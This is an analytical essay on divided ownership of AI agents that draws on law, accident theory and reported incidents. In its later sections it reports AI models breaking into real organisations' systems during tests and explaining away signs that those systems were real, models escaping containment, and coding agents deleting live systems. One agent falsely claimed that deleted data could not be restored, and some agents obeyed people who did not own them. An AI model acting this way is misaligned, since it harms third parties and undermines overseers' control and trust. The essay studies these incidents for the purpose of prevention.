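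Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the airline was therefore liable for negligent misrepresentation. It had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

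The case supports only limited conclusions. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms it did not produce. And the chatbot only provided information, whereas an agent can move money. Still, it is hard to see why a company should be less answerable for software that takes a customer's money than for software that misinforms the customer.

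The contradiction between the chatbot and the web page resembles the mismatch over the refund limit. Only the page stated the policy correctly. If different teams maintained the page and the chatbot, someone should have compared the two versions of the policy, but Rivers did not need to find out who.

### What the EU AI Act requires inside a company

The EU's AI Act regulates a company's internal arrangements more closely. It places duties on "deployers", the organisations or people that use an AI system under their own authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create certain serious risks, they must suspend its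 use and inform the provider and the authorities.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. A system in service before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. An ordinary refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The National Law Review's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, so an agent that screens job applicants is more likely to count.

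For such an agent, the requirement for both competence and authority could be hard to meet under dual ownership. The head of recruitment may know what a fair rejection looks like but be unable to change the agent's settings, while the platform team has the opposite problem. The company could give one person enough training and power to judge rejections and change the settings. It might instead appoint two overseers and argue that together they have the required competence and authority. The Act doesn't clearly rule this out, since it refers to "natural persons" in the plural and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. If regulators accept the second approach, a company could formally comply and still have nobody who can both recognise a bad setting and change it.

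The Act has a similar weakness when several companies are involved. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) criticise its reliance on fixed roles for providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. An agent's behaviour depends on all three, as well as on its tools and permissions, so each company may have only part of the relevant knowledge and control, and none may see the whole risk. This is the problem of many hands again, with companies in place of people. The Act relies on providers to pass information to deployers, but this doesn't help much if the information is late or too general, or if the deployer has no technical means of intervening.

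Toolmakers are the hardest case. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the companies behind an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so contracts largely govern their dealings with the system's provider. The payment company could be such a toolmaker in the version of the refund story where its system ignored the idempotency keys. The retailer can sue if its contract covers the fault. But suppose the payment company knew its system sometimes ignored keys, and only the retailer knew that its agent relied on them. Neither company alone could have foreseen the duplicates, and like the two owners, they do not form a group agent together.

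Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information that companies already report under the Act in a central body such as the EU's AI Office. That might reveal a fault that affects many retailers, but is unlikely to show that one retailer's limit applies to the wrong thing.

### Who has to prevent a repeat?

Compensation addresses the victim's loss, but the philosophical literature on collective responsibility also covers what a group should do to stop a harm from recurring. Before *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was decided, an airline employee admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The email, as the ruling describes it, does not identify who was responsible for the update. The Civil Resolution Tribunal can order a party to do something or stop doing it, but Rivers ordered only payment.

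Paying for a failure gives a company a reason to prevent the next one, and losing $144,000 gives it a stronger reason than losing C$812. But the cost may fall on people who had no part in the failure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* discusses Joel Feinberg's work on vicarious liability, which includes arrangements that punish a whole group for the faults of a few. If shareholders pay for the refund agent's duplicate refunds, the two owners may lose nothing and may not learn what to do differently. A manager might punish the wrong owner, or tell both to be more careful, which wouldn't help because each had already done the job as they understood it.

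The company therefore has to make its responsibility somebody's duty. The philosopher Garrath Williams argues that responsible agents must work together to divide up their responsibilities, and that regulation helps only organisations that are ready to act on its standards. Some banking regulators have gone further and made named managers accountable, but for most AI agents the company still chooses the person. After the weekend of duplicate refunds, the retailer could make the platform head responsible for confirming what every limit applies to, with the power to delay a launch until customer service answers. This would close what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in active responsibility, though it wouldn't make the platform head guilty of the original mistake.

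French later proposed a "principle of responsive adjustment," which explains why the company can't leave this undone. Under this principle, if a company learns that its practices caused a harm and doesn't change them, people may fairly hold it responsible for the original harm too, even if the harm was unintended. French applied the principle to the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand flight into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, which killed 257 people. Airline staff had changed the flight's coordinates without telling the crew.

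Once the retailer has investigated the refund agent's loss, it knows that checking the limit was nobody's job, and so does the executive who reads the findings. If the retailer covers the loss but leaves both job descriptions as they were, neither the retailer nor that executive can plead ignorance when such a loss happens again. This more modest argument concerns later losses, so it doesn't require the claim, which may seem strange, that what a company does in March can affect its blame for something that happened in February.

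## How do accidents arise where two controllers' duties meet?

Researchers who study accidents in organisations ask why competent people acted as they did and why nothing else stopped the harm. An investigator who only wants someone to blame for the refund agent's loss may stop after finding a culprit, or give up if neither owner seems to be at fault. Divided control comes up often in accident research because most of it covers aircraft, spacecraft, power stations and factories, where several people or departments often control the same hazard.

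### How organisations set up accidents

The psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is a mistake by someone working directly with a system, such as a pilot misreading a dial. A latent condition is a weakness that designers or managers created earlier, such as two dials that look alike, and it can go unnoticed for years. Organisations rely on several layers of defence, which Reason compared to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

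One latent condition can defeat two safeguards even when separate departments maintain them, so dividing ownership may help less than it seems to. Suppose customer service had also received an hourly list of every refund above $200. If whoever set up the list had interpreted "$200" the way the platform team did, the list would have stayed empty all weekend.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems have interactive complexity, meaning their parts affect one another in ways people don't expect or can't easily see. They also have tight coupling, meaning one event leads quickly to the next and leaves little chance to step in. The refund agent is a small example. A timeout, a retry rule and a limit per payment do little harm separately, but together they tripled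 900 refunds before anyone came in on Monday.

Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should be in charge. Complexity requires people close to the work who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires central command because there is no time to consult. Two owners can supply close knowledge of the work, but duplicate payments go out faster than the owners can reach each other on a Saturday. Perrow's pessimism is easier to resist for a refund agent than for a nuclear reactor, because the retailer could loosen the coupling by holding each refund for a day.

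The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and flights continued. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She also described structural secrecy, in which an organisation's specialisms, reporting lines and paperwork keep information from people who need it, even when nobody is hiding it.

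Both can happen under dual ownership. The platform team might let anyone in the company look at the agent's settings, but that doesn't help customer service if its staff can't understand them. And if the agent had been making a few duplicate payments every month, customer service might have got used to recovering them one by one, and the platform team might never have heard about them.

### Boundary areas and overlap areas

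The psychologist Jacques Leplat suggested that accidents are most likely in boundary areas, where two controllers' separate duties meet, and in overlap areas, where both controllers act on the same thing. The engineer Nancy Leveson adopts his suggestion in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

Leplat illustrates boundary areas with an iron and steel plant where accidents were frequent between the blast furnace and transport departments. A signal that showed transport workers the state of the furnace broke, and nobody fixed it because each department waited for the other to do so. Faverge suggested that such trouble grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common boss. In a similar case, the United States lost a Milstar military satellite because of a typing error in the data that its launch vehicle used for steering. Several groups tested the software,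 but each assumed that another group was testing it with the actual data.

Where two controllers' duties overlap, conflicting instructions can cause accidents. In 2002, two aircraft were on course to collide over southern Germany. The automatic collision-avoidance system gave the pilots one set of instructions and the air traffic controller gave another. Either set would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it, but one crew obeyed the system, the other obeyed the controller, and the aircraft collided.

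Leplat cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where different groups worked together, though these were a small share of all areas. This suggests that sharing work between groups contributes to accidents, but these areas may just be more dangerous because vehicles, cranes and molten metal meet there.

A dual-owner scheme creates both overlap and boundary areas. Both owners of the refund agent shape what it does, so its behaviour is an overlap area. Checking that the settings match the policy falls in a boundary area, where one owner's responsibility for the policy's wording meets the other's responsibility for the software.

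### How STAMP works

Leveson developed a method of accident analysis called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Process), which treats safety as a matter of control. It uses three main ideas:

- **Safety constraints.** These are conditions that must hold to prevent a loss, such as "the train must not move while its doors are open".
- **A control structure.** A controller is any person, organisation or device that enforces constraints on something else. Control actions, such as laws, orders or electronic commands, go down the structure, and feedback about their effects comes back up. Each controller usually answers to another one above it, from the machine's software up to the legislature.
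- **Process models.** A process model is a controller's picture of the thing it controls, including its current state and the ways it can change. A thermostat's model contains little more than the room's temperature and the target. An air traffic controller's model is far larger, and most of it is in the controller's head.

A controller therefore needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results and a reasonably accurate model. If any of these is missing, its control actions can be unsafe in four ways:

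1. It gives a command that is wrong or unsafe.
2. It doesn't give a command that safety requires.
3. It gives the right command too early or too late.
4. It stops a command too soon or continues it too long.

An analyst first identifies the constraint that failed, then draws the control structure and works upwards, asking at each level which actions were unsafe and why they made sense to the controller. The instructions from above may have been wrong, or the procedure may have been badly designed. A correct command may not have been carried out, or two controllers may have failed to coordinate. According to Leveson, accidents most often come from a controller's process model that doesn't match reality. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, for example, believed the ferry's doors were closed when he ordered it to leave.

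A controller's model can be wrong from the start or become wrong when the feedback is poor. It can also go out of date when one part of a system changes and related parts don't, which Leplat called asynchronous evolution. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different path from its predecessor, but engineers kept the predecessor's guidance software, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch.

These accidents can happen without a broken part. Software can do exactly what its programmers wrote and still cause an accident because they misunderstood what the system needed. *What is STPA?* (Leveson, 2013) describes Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a related technique used to look for such causes before an accident happens.

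### The Black Hawk shootdown

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On April 14, 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters there, killing all 26 people aboard. The lead pilot had mistaken them for Iraqi Hinds, a Russian helicopter. An Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

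Plenty of controllers were watching the area from an AWACS, a radar plane that works like an airborne control tower. Different controllers handled different stages of a flight, and the plane also carried the Airborne Command Element, an officer who represented the air commander.

| Controller | Job | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Army coordination centre | Ran the helicopters' missions | Reported the destinations to headquarters, but they never reached the air command |
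| Air command | Directed all aircraft in the zone | Issued a schedule without flight times for the helicopters |
| En-route controller (AWACS) | Handled aircraft going to and from the zone | Kept the helicopters after they entered, and believed they were near the border |
| Zone controller (AWACS) | Handled aircraft inside the zone | Had never spoken to the helicopters |
| Surveillance officer (AWACS) | Tracked unknown aircraft | Believed that her area lay south of the zone |
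| Airborne Command Element | Enforced the rules for attacking | Expected the pilots to ask him before firing |
| Instructors (AWACS) | Helped new crews on their first flight | One took a break and the other a nap |

The helicopters were in an overlap area because the Army centre assigned their missions, while the air command had authority over their movements in the zone. The two groups' common superior, the task force commander, was well above the people who planned flights. According to the official accident report, quoted by Leveson, most key staff at the air command and headquarters did not consider coordinating the helicopters part of their job.

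The boundary area here was the edge of the zone, where the en-route controller was supposed to hand aircraft over to the zone controller. But the helicopters usually flew only to Zakhu, a town just inside, and two handovers in a few minutes seemed a waste. The crews had therefore stopped handing them over, and nobody had written a procedure for helicopters. This was harmless until the helicopters flew on from Zakhu to Irbil, deep inside the zone. Their pilots reported the destination by its code name, "Lima". The en-route controller did not know which town that was and did not look it up.

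Snook developed the idea of practical drift in *Friendly Fire*, his book about the shootdown. Practical drift is the slow movement of local practice away from written procedure. Each group adopts shortcuts that suit its own work, and these do little harm while the groups seldom depend on one another. When the groups suddenly have to depend on one another, each expects the others to follow the written rules. The fighter pilots had read that no aircraft could enter the zone before fighters had searched it. But the helicopters often went in first, under an official exception that nobody had explained to the fighter pilots.

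The fighters arrived about an hour after the helicopters. The lead pilot found two slow aircraft on his radar. His electronic queries produced no reliable friendly response, and investigators never established why. He reported the contact to the AWACS twice. A controller first replied that the crew had no radar contact there, then that they had one, but did not say that it might be friendly. Yet according to GAO, the AWACS was receiving friendly signals from the helicopters in the minutes before the shootdown. The lead pilot made one pass, looked for three or four seconds and asked his wingman to confirm that these were Hinds. The wingman answered "Tally two", but later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters.

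The helicopter pilots could not hear any of this because they were on another radio frequency. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, trace this to a decision by commanders rather than a mistake by the pilots. The helicopters lacked the fighters' jam-resistant radios, so commanders had let them stay on the en-route frequency as a safety measure. The fighter pilots also had a list of aircraft types for which they should switch to an ordinary radio mode, and Black Hawks were not on it. As with the two versions of the $200 limit, each rule could seem sensible to the people who wrote it, but only someone who read both could see that they were incompatible.

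### Why didn't the extra controllers prevent it?

Several of the people involved were waiting for someone else to speak first. The Airborne Command Element heard the lead pilot's call and had the authority to stop the attack, but he testified that he had expected the pilots to ask for guidance and had not realised how quickly they would act. The instructors were there to answer questions, but the crew did not know it had anything to ask. Psychologists have studied in experiments whether people check less carefully when they know others are checking, but the shootdown can be explained without that effect.

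Extra controllers also don't help much if they share the same wrong process model. The AWACS mission commander testified that nobody was specifically responsible for monitoring helicopters in the zone. Another controller testified that one of the instructors had told the crew at a briefing not to pay attention to the helicopters. The instructor, whose job was to correct the crew's misunderstandings, had apparently helped to create one. Leveson doubts that the instructors would have changed the result if they had stayed at their posts.

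The task force commander had reason to think that all was well. He often flew in the helicopters as a passenger and heard their pilots report their routes to the AWACS, so he assumed that its crew was tracking them. He also flew F-16 fighters and saw the helicopters' flight times at F-16 briefings. But the F-16 squadron had those times only because its officers collected them, since F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter, and the F-15 squadron across the street did not collect them. The commander's feedback was accurate for the flights and briefings he attended, but it misled him about the others.

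GAO reports that within a day of the shootdown, commanders had the helicopters' flight times added to the daily schedule. This simple change gave the fighter pilots information that all the extra controllers had failed to pass on.

### Applying STAMP to the refund agent

Leveson (2019), in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, defines an accident broadly enough to include business losses, so the method can also be applied to the refund agent. The analysis starts with the constraints that failed:

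1. The retailer must not pay the same refund twice.
2. No customer may receive more than $200 without a person's review.

The executive who divided the work is at the top of the control structure, with customer service and the platform team at the same level below. The agent is below both teams and is also a controller. It gets its policy from customer service and its tools and permissions from the platform team, and it decides which refunds to make. Its requests go through payment software, which applies the limit and resends any request that gets no answer. The payment system is at the bottom and moves the money.

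| Controller | Control action | Process model | Information it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Divided the work | The two jobs cover everything | Whether the settings match the policy |
| Customer service | Set a limit of "$200" | The limit applies to each customer | How the software applies the limit |
| Platform team | Built the limit and turned on retries | The limit applies to each payment | What customer service meant |
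| Agent | Approved 900 refunds | Each customer gets $80 | Each customer's running total |
| Payment software | Sent each request three times | A request without an answer has not paid anyone | Confirmation of each payment |

The payment software's repeated requests were unsafe commands. A command was also missing, because nobody stopped the agent during the weekend. Idempotency keys would have corrected the bottom row of the table but not the second or third.

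To correct those rows, the retailer needs a constraint on the owners as well as on the software. Nobody may launch the agent until someone has confirmed that every limit means the same in the settings as in the policy. Neither owner has authority over the other, so the executive, as the nearest controller above both, has to impose the constraint. If Faverge was right, this is harder when the two owners' nearest common boss is the chief executive.

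The constraint also needs a feedback channel so that customer service can see what it is being asked to confirm. The platform team could send back an example in plain words: "A customer returns three $80 items in one weekend. The agent will pay $240 without review. Is that right?" Anyone in customer service could answer this without reading code. While the agent is working, a second channel should report each customer's total to someone who can switch the agent off on a Saturday.

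The missing feedback is easy to overlook because the agent sits between the two owners. Customer service can see that the agent approves the right customers, and the platform team can see that every payment is under the limit. Each sees its own half of the work going well, much as the task force commander did on his flights.

Such a table is easier to fill in after the loss than before it. An analyst who examined the agent before launch would still have to think to ask what the $200 applied to, and STAMP doesn't guarantee that. But the list of four unsafe actions gives the analyst somewhere to start. An analyst who asks when it would be unsafe to send a refund, or to approve one without review, would fairly quickly think of a customer who has already received that refund, or one who has already had several.

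### Can anyone still be to blame?

If an accident has 130 causes, each person involved can blame the causes that weren't theirs. Leveson accepts that her method will probably be of little use in lawsuits, because it doesn't assign blame to a person or group. She adds that the more one knows about an accident, the harder it is to find one person responsible. After the shootdown, the Air Force investigated 14 officers. Only the AWACS senior director, who supervised the controllers, faced a court-martial, and he was acquitted. Most of the others received letters of reprimand or milder rebukes. The Air Force later barred both fighter pilots from flying duties for three years.

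There is some evidence that focusing on the organisation can hide what individuals did. The rules required the fighter pilots to report an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, and they didn't. The official accident report left this out. Its senior legal adviser told GAO that the investigators had focused on command failures partly because managers had let operations deteriorate so badly. GAO found that including the pilots' duty might have raised further questions useful in the disciplinary proceedings.

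But this is a reason to make the analysis complete, and Leveson and colleagues include the missed report in theirs. Their analysis also protects people from unfair blame. The helicopter pilots who died were using the wrong frequency and the wrong identification code, but commanders had approved the frequency, and the Army's copy of the daily orders had for at least two years omitted the instruction to change codes. Someone who looked only at the final minutes might fault the pilots for both.

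STAMP shows how each person contributed, what they could control and what they knew, which covers three of the four conditions for blame. It doesn't settle the fourth, wrongdoing, which depends on what each person had a duty to do. The fighter pilots had a written duty to report, faced no threat from the helicopters and had time for another look. "We should have taken another pass", the wingman told GAO. Blaming the pilots is reasonable even though many others also made mistakes. The case for blaming the refund agent's owners is weaker, because neither had a duty to compare the limit with the policy.

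An inquiry into blame can still hinder an inquiry into causes. Leveson and colleagues note that the fighter pilots, who faced possible charges of negligent homicide, gave significantly different explanations a week after the shootdown than they had at first. To reduce this problem, the Air Force normally promises witnesses confidentiality in a safety investigation and collects evidence for legal and disciplinary use in a separate one. After the shootdown, the Secretary of Defense ordered the second kind, which discloses more to the public, and the Air Force dropped the safety investigation it had just begun. A retailer could hold both kinds of inquiry, and would probably learn more about the $200 limit from the confidential one.

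## What have AI agent incidents shown about divided ownership?

The refund agent is fictional, so the story determines what its owners know. Real incidents are messier, and much of the evidence comes from companies describing their own mistakes. Five questions make the incidents easier to compare: who set the agent's task, who set its access, what one side knew that the other didn't, who answered in public, and how ownership changed afterwards.

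### The Claude tests that were accidentally online

Before releasing a Claude model, Anthropic measures how well the model can hack. In a typical exercise, the model must find information hidden in a fictional company's systems. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several AI companies, built the exercises that went wrong in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. Claude came across real organisations' systems, mostly treated them as part of the exercise, and entered them. In the most serious case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September.

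Anthropic and Irregular only partly fit the roles of purpose owner and integration owner. Irregular ran the environment, including its network connection, but it also designed the scenarios. For one of them, it made up a company name that matched a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this to "human oversight". Anthropic supplied the model without the safeguards that normally block hacking. It also told the model that there was no internet access, although Irregular ran the equipment that determined whether this was true.

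Anthropic's and Irregular's accounts leave unclear what each company knew. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which suggests that one expected internet access and the other didn't, but it also writes that neither company knew about the misconfiguration. Irregular calls the access unintentional while arguing that realistic tests sometimes need it. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that a person familiar with the matter told Axios the AI companies and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures for tests that typically had internet access.

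If Irregular's engineers knew that such tests normally ran online, the two companies were in much the same position as the refund agent's owners, and a short conversation would have exposed the problem. If nobody at either company knew, someone would have had to test the connection to find it. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented the incidents, and that either company could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Neither company says in its account whose job it was to check those routes.

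The fourth incident dates from January, but no one noticed it for months. Anthropic began looking only on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, and that its logs are full of suspicious activity by design. This makes monitoring hard, but an owner who can't tell a simulated attack from a real one has more reason to make sure the environment is sealed.

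### How much was the model's own doing?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. In September, it withdrew that judgement because it had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning, where they repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. On closer review, Anthropic found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and to continue the task despite the possible harm.

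Anthropic tested this by restarting the models partway through the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when the signs of a real environment were stronger, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. A clear statement of which systems were off limits might therefore have prevented the Opus incident, though perhaps not the Mythos one.

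In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online, and there was no misunderstanding about the connection because the Institute had deliberately provided it. Anthropic nevertheless thinks its own four incidents would not have happened in a sealed environment. Both can be true, because the confusion between the two companies helps explain why the models had a connection they weren't supposed to have, but not everything they did with it.

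### One evaluator, several AI companies

Irregular's other customers had similar incidents. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* quotes a Meta spokesperson who attributed one to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model also changed the hacked company's internal systems. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May but stopped once it identified them as real. An Irregular spokesperson told Axios that the same security issues caused the Google incident and the others.

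The companies answered for this shared problem quite differently. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Meta named its contractor. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with Google's partner on the changes the partner had since made. Anthropic's statement is the most generous, but it accepts responsibility for repairs without settling who was to blame, and Anthropic said in the same sentence that many factors contributed.

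Several companies relied on the same supplier to have set up its environment properly. A platform team inside one company can be in the supplier's position if it connects a hundred agents for a hundred purpose owners. One wrong default then affects every owner, and each may assume that the others would have noticed.

Irregular responded publicly in an unsigned post, as CyberScoop reported in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that the post didn't give dates for the corrective measures or name who owned them, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of the three incidents it disclosed in July. An outsider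 therefore can't tell how many mistakes there were or who made them.

The changes that followed deal more directly with the boundary between the companies. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions, set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Evaluators must by default use a sealed environment, verified before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the exercise is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it. They should monitor each run so that they can end it if the model goes out of bounds. Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and agreeing it with the customer.

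One of Anthropic's new conditions is that prompts should tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The claim about access is false if whoever runs the network hasn't set it up as the prompt's writer expects. The instruction still makes sense in that case, although the model may disobey it.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, describes a more recent incident at another evaluator, Trajectory Labs. In an October test, agents given an impossible task probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Agents reached the site again during a later, unapproved test. Checking that the task was solvable might have prevented the first episode. For the second, it is more useful to ask how a test could start without approval.

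### When one company controls the task and the access

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search involved no outside evaluator. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was running internal hacking tests when its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not told them to target Hugging Face.

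On September 20, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a kill switch also failed. Different teams at OpenAI may have owned the training run and the network controls. But in both incidents a model got past a barrier, which can happen even when everyone agrees on the barrier's purpose.

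OpenAI's response covered both technical controls and who may let a model continue. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes that as an aspiration. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had strengthened containment and used its own best models to attack it. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a model had to pass one review before moving from research to use by staff and another before release.

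These reviews take place when a model passes from one set of users to another. This timing is sensible because a safeguard that is good enough for a sealed research environment may not be good enough for employees with access to company data. A review also makes whoever approved the move the obvious person to question afterwards, provided they had the information and authority to refuse.

OpenAI also built a central system for stopping its research models. *Control Room* describes how the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide. The refund agent's owners could have had an equally fast switch and still lost most of the $144,000 if nobody was responsible for deciding to use it on a Saturday. Anthropic has tried to remove the delay in deciding for some of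 its tests, using software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Somebody still has to be responsible for the software's false alarms and for what it misses.

### Coding agents on live systems

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to one of its services in December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The newspaper's sources said this was one of at least two disruptions involving Amazon's AI tools.

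Amazon published a rebuttal saying that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It denied that a second event had affected AWS. It called the cause "user error, not AI error" and said that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) could have caused the same problem with any tool or without one. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a motive to clear the tool of blame, but the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

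Both accounts involve an agent with more access than it should have had. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". This leaves open who granted the permissions and who expected narrower ones. If they were different people, calling the incident "user error" may blame the engineer for someone else's configuration. Employees also told the Financial Times that AI tools got the same permissions as the engineers using them. Whoever set up an engineer's role therefore also set an agent's access, perhaps without knowing that an agent would use it.

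Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. According to the Financial Times, such changes normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers involved hadn't needed it. The new rule adds a reviewer, but that person has to understand what the agent might do with the access as well as why the engineer wants it.

An earlier case at Replit, whose agent builds software from plain-English instructions, fits the refund-limit pattern better. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application. He told it not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data.

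Lemkin set the task and its limits, while Replit determined what the agent could access. The freeze was only an instruction, and no setting enforced it. Someone who builds software by talking to an agent could easily assume that "don't change anything" would work as a lock. Replit was much better placed to know that it wouldn't, and to expect customers to give such instructions. This makes responsibility easier to assign than in the refund story. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and said that deleting the data should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones, so that the protection no longer depended on the agent obeying an instruction.

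### Which incidents does divided ownership explain?

| Incident | Who set the task? | Who set the access? | What was missing? | Who answered publicly? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude tests, 2026 | Irregular designed it; Anthropic told the model it was offline | Irregular | Anthropic didn't know the machines were online; accounts conflict about Irregular | Anthropic, then Irregular | Evaluators must use verified, sealed environments by default and monitor runs |
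| Meta and Google tests, 2026 | Irregular ran the tests; the companies' part in the instructions is unclear | Irregular | Knowledge that the models could get online | Spokespeople for Meta and Irregular; a Google vice president | Irregular changed its testing processes |
| OpenAI training, September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | An effective barrier; no known split in knowledge | OpenAI | Offline training, reviews between stages, a central way to halt models |
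| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Engineers | Whoever configured the role, not publicly named | Knowledge of how broad the permissions were | Amazon | Peer review for access to live systems |
| Replit, July 2025 | The customer | Replit | The customer didn't know that his freeze locked nothing | Replit's chief executive | Separate development and live databases |

Divided ownership explains the Replit case better than it explains the others. It partly explains the incidents at Irregular, where the exercise and its network connection did not match what the AI company told the model. Accident researchers would recognise this as a boundary area. The Kiro case may belong in the same group, but only if different people chose the task and configured the role. Based on what is publicly known, divided ownership does not explain OpenAI's September escape or the behaviour of Mythos 5 after the UK institute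 deliberately put it online.

These incidents are a small and probably skewed sample. When two companies are involved, each has a reason to describe the other's part, as Meta did, so divided ownership between companies tends to become public. When ownership is divided between two departments, the company can conceal that by using a phrase like "user error". Public reports rarely name internal roles, and customers seldom need them to, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The incidents therefore can't show how often a purpose owner and an integration owner inside one company fail to understand each other.

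One of the few accounts from inside a company concerns Anthropic's training, where models learn by attempting tasks in simulated environments. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changes to these environments for roughly a month and asked their owners to test and fix what they had built. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including broken tasks and tasks on which a model could cheat. Every fixed environment needed a new certification before Anthropic could use it again. Some flawed environments still passed because human reviewers dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms. Having both an owner and a reviewer evidently didn't ensure that someone acted on a warning, and Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

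### Whom does an agent treat as its owner?

So far, the owners have been people a company or customer would recognise as owners, but an agent may respond to someone else. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira, Chris Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, a chat service, long-term memory, files and the ability to run commands on a computer. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also talk to it. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents, sometimes normally and sometimes trying to make them misbehave. The paper describes 11 cases in detail.

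Several agents followed requests from people who did not own them. One gave 124 email records to someone who had no right to them. In another case, a non-owner asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the message containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it disabled its own email set-up, which its owner had wanted it to use. This left the message on the mail provider's server.

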